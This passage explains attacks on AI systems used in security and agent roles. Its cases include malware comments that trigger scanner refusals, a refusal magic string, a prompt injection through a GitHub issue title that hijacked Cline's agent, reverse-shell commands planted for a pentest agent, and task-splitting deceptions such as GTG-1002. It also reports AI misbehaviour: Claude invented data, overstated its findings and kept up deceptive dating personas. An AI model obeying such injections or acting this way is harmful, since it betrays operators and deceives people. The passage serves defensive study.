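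If an operator reviews a series of emails in one conversation, an email that causes a refusal could also block the verdicts on all those that follow. Anthropic warns developers that the model will continue to refuse unless they remove the text that caused the refusal or clear the conversation. Operators can prevent this by starting a new conversation for every email.

### Malware that mentions weapons

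In June 2026, attackers tried to provoke such refusals in a campaign called Hades. They published malicious versions of packages on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. The malware stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers, then used some of the keys to infect more packages. The security company Zscaler's history of the attacks, *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), counts 37 infected files in 19 packages in the wave discovered on 8 June. The security company Socket later found another 23, which it reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*.

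The main malicious file begins with a long comment, so a language model reading from the top processes the comment before any harmful code. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the attackers use the comment to tell the model it has no safety rules, then ask it for biological and nuclear weapons.

Security companies disagree about what the comment is for. Socket thinks the comment's author wanted to make the scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malware. StepSecurity (2026), which analysed an infected machine-learning package called ensmallen, describes the text as an instruction to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report.

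The attackers may have wanted either a refusal or a favourable report, but the two methods interfere with each other, because a model that refuses because of the weapons request can't write the report. This makes no difference in a system that fails open, which would accept the package either way. In a system that fails closed, the weapons request could ruin an attempt that might otherwise have produced a false verdict.

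Tom's Hardware reports that a user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file, and the service paused the chat. The outlet calls this test unscientific. The test suggests that the comment can stop a general chatbot, but a person was there to notice the pause. It doesn't show that any automated scanner let the malware through.

Socket also reports that its AI scanner identified one of the malicious packages, langchain-core-mcp. That package didn't include the file with the comment, so the detection isn't evidence that the scanner can resist the comment. Socket points out that conventional methods still work, such as searching for known patterns, analysing the structure of the code and watching what the code does.

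The case attracted more attention than most, so it can look like several cases. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) and SC Media's coverage both discuss malware that mentions weapons, but they rely on Socket's account and describe the same attack.

### The refusal string found beside leaked malware

Hades grew out of Shai-Hulud, a series of attacks on software packages that began in September 2025. On 12 May 2026, someone published the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads copies of itself, on the code-sharing website GitHub. They used the name TeamPCP, the group thought to be behind the earlier attacks. Zscaler considers the authorship of later attacks less certain because anyone can now reuse the code.

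The leak drew attention to another way of causing a refusal. Anthropic had published a string of characters that made its Claude models refuse every time, so that developers could test whether their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that outsiders could also use the string to stop Claude if they could get it into a prompt. One copy could block a session until someone removed it. A dishonest customer could put the string into their own conversations to prevent an automated compliance check from reading them.

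The security researcher Olejnik describes a similar danger for systems that assess documents or source code. If the string appeared in a comment or a footer, the model could stop before running any checks.

Accounts differ on where the string appeared. SentinelLABS writes that it was in the leaked Shai-Hulud code. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, published soon after the leak, places it in a GitHub account that held a copy of the code. OX thought the string was meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the account's profile. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), a detailed analysis of the leaked source code, does not mention the string.

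It is also unclear who put the string there. Dataminr (2026) treats the use of such strings as a deliberate tactic of TeamPCP, but OX Security could not tell whether the account belonged to the group. OX suspected a connection mainly because the account and the group both used cats as a theme. The string was probably next to the malware rather than inside it, and an admirer may have added it.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string's effect by May 2026, so the string may already have been useless when the code leaked. Operators could also have protected themselves by deleting it from everything they sent to the model, because its characters never changed. A request for weapons is harder to filter out because an attacker can word it in many ways.

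### Why safety training creates this weakness

Refusal training is meant to stop dishonest customers from misusing a model, but a malware author can exploit it by putting a comment about weapons in a file. The model may then refuse to analyze the file, even though the malware scanner's operator only wants to know what the file does. More cautious models are easier to stop this way.

One possible remedy is to make the safety system ignore any request inside material under review, but a customer could then get forbidden help by presenting a request as a document for review. This problem has the same cause as prompt injection. In both cases, the model has to infer which words express what its user wants.

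Refusals can also hinder security work when no attacker is trying to cause them. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware steals passwords uses many of the same words as a criminal who wants to write one. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, an entry in Promptfoo's database of weaknesses in language models, summarises a 2026 paper on how safety training fails people who defend computer systems. The paper reports the problem in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now old, so the paper is a poor guide to how often current models refuse such work.

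Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again. Its service can do this automatically for most models. The exception is Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast model built for repetitive work. Customers who use it have to program the second attempt themselves.

When the first model returns no verdict, a second may supply one, but this lets the sender of the email influence which model reviews it. If the second model is easier to deceive, the sender could include one passage that makes the first model refuse and another that gives the second a false assurance. An operator should test the backup model against attacks as thoroughly as the main one.

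Developers can also check a security company's identity and purpose, then give it access to a model with fewer restrictions. Such a model would be less likely to refuse to examine malware, even if the code included a comment about weapons. But a criminal who stole an approved company's account would get the same access, and the arrangement doesn't help an employer whose mail filter still uses a standard model.

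### Answers that are cut off or come too late

A model can recognise the parcel email as phishing and still fail to stop it. Operators usually limit the length of the model's answer. If the email gets the model to write a long discussion before filling in the verdict field, the answer may reach the limit first, and the software then receives an explanation without a verdict.

Other answers are complete but unusable, as some were in the tests by Koide and colleagues and by Cloudflare. A person reading such an answer might still learn that the page was phishing, but a program that reads only the verdict field would not.

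Time is a separate limit. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every token of it delays the verdict:

time until the verdict ≈ tokens written up to the verdict ÷ tokens written per second

A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 4 seconds to write 200 tokens. If something in an email makes it write 6,000, it needs two minutes. A mail system that waits 30 seconds would give up before the model finished, even though the model was working correctly and might have reached the right verdict.

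The sender of a phishing email dated 20 August 2025 may have tried to cause such a delay. The email imitated a notice from Gmail that the recipient's password was about to expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* (2025) reports that a researcher named Anurag found hidden text in the email's source code. The text contained instructions for any language model that read it to go through long loops of reasoning and produce irrelevant points of view.

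The email reached the recipient's inbox, but Cyber Security News does not report that a language model examined it on the way, so the effect of the hidden text is hypothetical. The outlet attributes the delivery to the sender's use of SendGrid, a legitimate mailing service, and to the email passing two of three standard checks on its origin.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a security conference that February, studies the general method through attacks that make commercial language models think without end. It focuses on the cost to the company that runs the model, since long answers use a lot of computing power. A phishing email needs a much smaller effect, because it only has to delay the answer past the mail system's time limit.

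### Failing open and failing closed

Zscaler compares two ways a scanner can miss a malicious package. The model may follow a planted instruction and declare the package clean, or it may refuse to analyse the package and the software may count the refusal as a pass. The company advises operators never to clear a file that a scanner refuses to analyse, and to send it for further review instead. Following this advice would also defeat the other attacks in this section, provided the software recognises every form a missing verdict can take.

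The disadvantage is that someone has to deal with the items the system holds back. Suppose an automated reviewer examines 100,000 items a day and sends 0.5% of them to people because it has no valid verdict. If each person can review 50 items a day, the operator needs 10 reviewers:

| Share sent to people | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 10 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100 |

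The model still decides 95% of the cases in the second row, but the operator needs ten times as many staff. An attacker could cause most of this increase by sending about 4,500 extra emails that make the model refuse. This would cost very little for a criminal who already sends spam in bulk.

If the operator keeps only 10 reviewers, the queue grows by 4,500 items a day and reaches 22,500 after five days. The reviewers could keep up by examining 500 items each per day, but in an eight-hour day that would cut the time for each item from almost ten minutes to less than one, and they would probably miss more of the harmful ones. The operator could also release any item that has waited for a day, but the system would then fail open after a delay. An attacker who knew this rule could flood the queue, then send the real phishing emails while the flood continued.

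Blocking every item without a verdict would remove the queue. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the model fails on honest items. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 items are harmful, and the 500 without a verdict include 200 harmful ones. A missing verdict is then strong evidence of harm, raising the chance that an item is harmful from 1% to 40%, but the operator would also block 300 honest items a day. The operator could reduce that number by trying another model first and blocking or reviewing only the items that still have no verdict.

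The harm caused by a delay also varies. A programmer can usually wait a few days for the newest version of a package, and Zscaler recommends a waiting period for all new releases, whether or not a scanner has flagged them. An employer can't hold back a customer's urgent email for as long. An operator might therefore fail closed for software packages and attachments, where a delay does little harm and a mistake can infect a whole network, and accept more risk for plain messages from people who have written before.

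## Taking over systems that can act

A deceived mail filter can do little more than deliver the parcel email. Some operators give language models more power. An agent may close security alerts, reset a customer's password, help to publish software or run commands to examine a suspicious file. An outsider who can steer such an agent can use its permissions, which usually go far beyond the outsider's own.

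### The confused deputy

David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, which uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose, for example, that a company's staff use an ordinary program to convert documents. The program can also write to the company's billing file, which the staff can't open. An employee asks it to convert a document and save the result under the billing file's name. The computer confirms that the program may write to that file and lets it overwrite the bills. The mistake was to check the program's authority instead of the employee's, so the employee didn't need to break a password or exploit a flaw in the computer's permissions.

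Engineers can fix an ordinary program by attaching the employee's identity to every request, so that the computer blocks access to the billing file. This is harder with an agent because the command the model writes doesn't record whose text prompted it.

The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names the tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software reads the call, carries it out with the operator's credentials and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. An attack has to get through every stage:

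chance of damage = P(agent reads the text) × P(model writes the harmful call, having read it) × P(software runs the call) × P(the action reaches something valuable)

Each probability assumes that the attack has passed the earlier stages. Training a model to resist injection lowers the chance that it writes the harmful call. The operator decides which calls the software will run and what they can reach, and can reduce the chance that an attack passes either of these stages to zero, no matter how easily the model is deceived.

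### A security agent attacked by its target

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed how a hostile target can attack an agent that does this work. They tested the attack on Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for such agents from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. Rynning, who works at Oracle, had discovered and reported the weakness they exploited.

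In their main example, the agent asked a web server for its basic details and received an ordinary reply. It then downloaded the server's page, which contained a note disguised as a system message. The note described a supposed security flaw in the page and gave an encoded command to exploit it. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have opened a reverse shell, a connection from the tester's computer that lets the attacker control it. The researchers intercepted the command less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

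Another hostile page got the agent to send the server its environment variables, which are settings that often include the keys to paid services. In another test, the agent wrote a complete program to open the reverse shell.

CAI had enclosed the server's reply in markers that included an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that these markers made the note look more trustworthy, but they report no comparison with an agent that lacked them. The agent's job is a simpler explanation. The operator had told it to exploit flaws automatically if possible, and a hidden command on a suspicious server is the kind of thing a penetration tester hopes to find.

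The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also claims a 100% success rate, counting a variant as successful if it worked at least once. Plain commands succeeded in all 20 attempts and encoded ones in 39 of 40, so an attacker did not need to disguise commands to an unprotected agent. Instructions hidden in code comments succeeded least often, in 7 of 10 attempts.

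CAI now has four layers of defence. The agent can work inside a container, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach if hijacked. Software searches web pages for signs of injection before the model reads them, blocks the agent from saving scripts that decode and run hidden commands, and checks the agent's inputs and outputs. With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

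That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested the defences on the same 14 attacks they had built them to stop. One filter searches for a phrase that appears in two of the published attack texts. All 14 variants had already beaten an earlier set of guardrails in CAI. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also scored well against fixed attacks, and they still failed. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own protection fragile. They also claim a false positive rate below 0.1% without describing any test on harmless pages.

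The danger applies to any agent that reads a hostile server's replies and can run commands, but the 91.4% rate doesn't carry over to other products. It comes from one tool with an unnamed model, tested by its own maker. CAISI found in its hijacking tests that even for a single agent, the rate depends heavily on the attack used.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source programming assistant with millions of users. Its developers work on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to sort these issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

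The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the software copied the issue's title into the prompt. *Clinejection* describes his test of this weakness on his own copy of the project. He wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper tool before continuing. The agent obeyed in every attempt, and installing the tool ran code of his choice. He doesn't say how many attempts he made. The same model resisted most single injections in Gray Swan's tests, but a low average success rate for attacks gives operators little protection if one well-chosen request can exploit their agent.

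The agent had few formal permissions. It could read the source code but not change it, and it could reply to issues. But GitHub lets the automated jobs in a project share a cache, a store of files they can reuse instead of downloading them again. Cline's nightly release job used that cache, and it also held the tokens, or digital keys, for publishing new versions. An intruder who could run code through the issue agent could replace the genuine files in the cache with altered ones. The release job would load the altered files that night and run the intruder's code, which could then access the publishing tokens.

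Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company then began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public library that distributes Cline's command-line program. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

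On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may differ, since one machine can download a package several times. Cline calls the change benign and found no stolen user data, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

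The thief probably got in through the issue agent, but this has not been proven. Khan found failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache. He calls the issue agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a commentary on the case, states as fact that the intruder found Khan's test code before he published his report and then used the injection. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he never tested openly on Cline's real project.

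Rizwan compares giving the agent a shell to giving one to every GitHub user. Cline has dropped the agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Its release jobs have also stopped using the cache, and this change would protect the tokens even if an outsider took over another agent.

### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by openly asking Meta's AI support assistant for access, whereas the Cline intruder probably had to disguise an instruction as something else. Meta had introduced the assistant in March with the power to reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and the code let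 the hacker choose a new password.

The hackers defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account and took short usernames, which sell for large sums. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected in a notice it filed in Maine, listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to the notice, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, so the method worked for about six weeks before Meta noticed. SecurityWeek describes the people as potentially affected, so the number of completed takeovers may be lower.

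Reports conflict over whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, protected accounts from the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attack bypassed it. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it, and they had no obvious reason to understate their success. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, also says the attack affected only accounts without it.

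In its notice, quoted in the same article, Meta says the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which should have refused the request if the email address did not belong to the account. The Decoder nevertheless calls the attack essentially a prompt injection. Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies as one, and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step.

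Willison has the better argument, because the hackers did not need to make the model depart from Meta's instructions. The model's job was to help people back into their accounts. It was still a confused deputy, since it changed an address for someone who had no right to change it. A model that resisted every injection would have made the same mistake, because nothing in the conversation could show whether the person owned the account.

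The check therefore has to happen outside the model. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the address on file or to a device the owner has already verified. That would stop most impostors, but it would also shut out owners who have lost both, and they are among the people who most need account recovery. Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts. After a spokesman said the problem was fixed, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

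### Instructions where an agent expects them

Programming agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which developers leave instructions about a project. In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that the file looked like engineering notes and contained instructions to install a harmful package and send out the keys to the user's sessions. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company doesn't know how the file got there but suspects it came from a website, since browsers can save such files without asking.

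The company then reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Training an agent to distrust instructions in documents is of limited use here because this file is meant to give the agent instructions, so the agent would have to judge who put the file there.

Criminals also distribute hostile instructions through add-ons that extend an agent's abilities. OX Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the components it flagged as suspicious, it found prompt injection or tool poisoning (false or hidden instructions in an agent's tools) in 22% of MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools, and 26% of agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, they don't measure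 how common such instructions are among all add-ons.

An agent may detect an attack only after carrying it out. Researchers at the security company Salt Labs showed this with Manus, an agent that can read its owner's Gmail. When they emailed it a hidden instruction, Manus recognised the text as malicious. But when they wrote the instruction in a rare form of encoded JavaScript, Manus decoded it by running it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus warned its owner only after the code had run. The code was harmless, and Manus's developers have since fixed the flaw. The order wouldn't have mattered for a system that only gives a verdict on emails, because a late warning can still keep an email out of the inbox.

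### How permissions change the damage

Suppose a security agent investigates an alert about an unknown program on an employee's laptop. The intruder has left a note beside the program, falsely describing it as an approved maintenance tool and asking the reader to add it to the list of exceptions. This completely deceives the model. What happens next depends on what the operator allows the agent to do.

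| Permissions | What the deceived agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Writes a report that calls the program approved | The alert stays open, but the report may mislead an analyst |
| Suggest-only | Proposes closing the alert and adding the exception | Nothing changes unless an analyst agrees |
| Full | Closes the alert and adds the exception | The program keeps running, and later scans ignore it |

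Most organisations in Darktrace's survey did not let AI take even small remedial actions without human oversight, which puts them in one of the first two rows. Approval protects them only if the analyst looks at the evidence. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary sees the intruder's claim in the agent's words, without the suspicious note it came from. An analyst who approves hundreds of correct suggestions a day is also likely to stop checking them carefully.

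A label such as "read-only" can also mislead. Cline's agent had read-only access to the source code, but an intruder could use its shell and the shared cache to reach the publishing tokens. An agent that can read confidential files and open web pages may leak what it reads without changing any files, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. An operator therefore has to consider everything an agent's tools can do together. Some designs avoid part of this problem by separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that acts.

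### Text planted for attackers' agents

Criminals also use agents to break into computers. Those agents have to read what their targets send back, and defenders can exploit this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that misleading text in an agent's surroundings can redirect it, even if the defender has no access to the attacker's model.

Some early attempts failed. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes planting text that imitated the agents' own reasoning format, as well as long warnings that their actions were immoral and illegal. The agents ignored both, even after the researchers used software to improve the wording.

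Mantis, a system described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), did much better. It set up decoys beside a computer's real services, including a file server that let anyone log in and a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Language models' training data describes many such weaknesses from hacking competitions, so an attacking agent would probably try them first. Once the agent broke into a decoy, Mantis hid instructions in the reply so that a person watching the screen would not see them.

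Waiting for the break-in gave the defender good evidence that the visitor was hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also observed that an agent was easier to steer after it had made some progress towards its goal, so waiting made the defender's attack on the agent easier.

The instructions had one of two aims. Some created a "tarpit" that kept the agent busy with pointless actions and fed it large amounts of text, which wasted the attacker's time and money. The more aggressive ones got the agent to open a reverse shell on the attacker's own machine, a technique Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning later used against CAI. Pasquini and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if the agent failed to break into the real system and the defender achieved the intended aim. They report more than 95% effectiveness against agents using GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models.

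All of those models are old, and developers now train models to resist injection. Hacking back is also risky because the attacker may be working from an innocent person's computer, and breaking into it may be illegal. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged the legal and ethical difficulties and kept their experiments inside isolated systems.

Later research relies more on false evidence than on commands. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders so that defenders can divert or study them. *AgentTrap* (2026) presents one that adapts its false replies to what the agent has just tried, which should deceive the agent for longer than a fixed script would. The decoy works by misleading the agent about the progress of its attack rather than by giving it orders, so training the agent to ignore planted instructions offers little protection.

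*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) combines deception with isolation. A language model reads an application's source code and plans decoys to suit it. When a visitor's behaviour confirms an attack, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, including any that contain a working exploit. In one set of experiments, every real target stayed safe and every confirmed break-in took place on the copy. The router must identify the right visitors, but once it has redirected an attacking agent, the protection no longer depends on fooling that agent.

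Attackers can instruct their agents to look for such traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent, Rouxii, that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. Anyone can study open-source honeypots in advance, so the agent may do worse against private ones. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that research on deception has often treated an attacker's ability to recognise it as fixed. Rouxii's results contradict that assumption, since its ability changed with its prompt.

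However, recognising a trap may not protect an agent. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites Prinos and colleagues (2026), who found that agents continue to act on traps they say they have recognised. Manus similarly ran the hostile code and warned about it afterwards.

Companies have begun to use these methods outside the laboratory, and one has already used them on the wrong target. In December 2026 a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing services, was answering his agent's ordinary queries with instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company asked for his login name, email address and internet address, as well as the agent's task, instructions and tools. He sent none of it. No evidence has emerged that any agent did, but the company hasn't said whether it received such data.

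The developer checked the connection's certificate and got the same reply from a different program, so the text almost certainly came from Alibaba Cloud. The company confirmed that it had sent such prompts to distinguish suspected automated abuse from normal use, and said that a user's frequent calls through an agent had triggered them. Frequent calls don't explain why a single request later produced the same reply. Alibaba Cloud has promised to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and to stop delivering its anti-abuse measures as prompts.

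Frequent calls are weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate agents make them too. Mantis acts only after a visitor has broken into a decoy, so ordinary queries like this developer's would not have triggered it.

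## Deceiving a model into assisting an attack

A criminal with an account at an AI service can talk directly to a model, whereas the sender of the parcel email has no direct contact with the model that reviews it. The criminal can ask the service's model to write the email, build the payment page or look for weaknesses in a company's network. To succeed, the criminal has to get past the model's refusal training and the monitoring by the provider, the company that runs the service.

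Two deceptions recur in the threat reports that AI companies publish about the misuse they find. Some customers claim an innocent identity or purpose, some split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent, and many do both.

### A false identity or purpose

In November 2025, Google described attackers who had posed as security researchers or students in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into systems as an exercise. One attacker first asked Google's Gemini model to find vulnerabilities in a compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be in a competition, and according to Google, Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system. The attacker kept using the story for several weeks.

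A model can't verify a user's stated reason for a request from the conversation alone. A genuine penetration tester has permission from the company under test, but an impostor could paste a forged permission into the prompt. The model can notice details that don't fit, such as a supposed competition whose target is a real ministry's mail server, but an attacker can leave those out.

Sometimes the customer gives the false identity to the model instead. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes how the group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in embedded devices, then asked for help finding flaws in router software. A Chinese group, APT31, posed as a security expert to get plans for testing attacks, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026). Honest users also tell models to act as experts, hoping for better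 answers, so the phrasing alone is weak evidence of deception.

### Splitting a job into harmless pieces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks spread over later, smaller sessions. The results included fake login windows and web pages that delivered malicious content only to visitors in Iran.

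An invented example shows why checking each message separately fails. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and criminals use 100 of them to build phishing sites. Each criminal asks for a copy of a login page, a script that forwards what visitors type, and a rule that shows the page only in one country. Honest customers occasionally need these things too, and 2% of them ask for each. If the provider flags every account that asks for a copy of a login page, it flags about 20,000 honest customers along with the 100 criminals, so only 0.5% of the flagged accounts belong to criminals.

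Asking for all three pieces is much stronger evidence of criminal intent than asking for one. If an honest customer's needs for the three pieces are independent, only 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 of honest customers, or eight in a million, ask for all three. A provider that looks at each account's requests together would flag 108 accounts, 93% of them criminal. But a criminal who uses a different account for each piece avoids this check as well.

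Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes ScopeCreep, a campaign in which Russian-speaking developers signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one session and made small improvements to their malware.

In other cases, most of the evidence of harm is outside the conversation. A studio in China used Claude to play invented people in more than 20 dating apps presented as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for messages through the apps. Anthropic says that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play product and that no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. This account excuses its safeguards a little too much, because the instructions also told the personas never to admit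 that they were automated. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-known case combines both deceptions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built its attack system around the programming agent Claude Code and connected it mostly to standard penetration-testing tools.

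The operators deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The false purpose made these tasks seem reasonable, and splitting them up hid the wider operation, which might have contradicted the story.

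The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a vulnerability, using stolen passwords or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

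Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, which at its peak involved thousands of requests at several per second. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It doesn't explain which measurement led to the detection or how long the group had already been active, so outsiders can't judge how quickly its monitoring worked.

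Claude's errors also hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers criticised the evidence soon after publication. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations need to find the same intruder in their own systems. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else does.

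Beaumont's objection is the stronger one, because outsiders could not check Anthropic's account without those traces or the victims' names. The 80% to 90% figure is especially hard to assess. Anthropic bases it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests but does not show the calculation, and a share of requests would mean something different from a share of working hours. Even an accurate figure would understate the importance of the people, who made the decisions the operation depended on.

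Later reports make the general method more believable. Anthropic found in 2026 that criminals, hacktivists and state groups were using similar systems, and this time published indicators for several cases. Google described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Neither report independently confirms what happened in the GTG-1002 campaign.

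### When the deception failed

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those requests helped OpenAI understand a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

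In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of banned accounts. One asked for personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and the models refused. The other asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. Both groups still got comments and images for their propaganda, though OpenAI found little sign that real people engaged with the posts.

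Users often responded to a refusal by rewording the request. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. In another case, Claude declined to produce a "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to Chinese state security. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

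The wording also mattered when Iranian security units asked Claude for help. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it built many of their surveillance tools, including a browser extension that collected people's identities while disguised as a prayer-times utility. The models seem better at recognising a harmful purpose when the user states it than when they have to infer it from a technical task. This fits the case of the Iranian malware developer, whose openly malicious requests mostly failed.

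The main aim of one Russian-speaking criminal group was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen methods, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, none of these gave it access to the model, though the group stole other companies' access keys.

Like the security companies' reports on phishing emails, the model providers' reports cover only misuse that someone discovered. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but we can't tell from that number what share of criminals it caught. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so the safeguard failures described there may not be typical.

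### How a provider enforces its rules

The first barrier is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model examples of forbidden and permitted requests and adjusts it to make it more likely to refuse the forbidden ones. The trained model answers or refuses each request based on the current conversation. It normally has no record of what the same person asked in another session or under another name.

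A separate misuse classifier can block an exchange even if the main model was willing to help, and it can alert investigators. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

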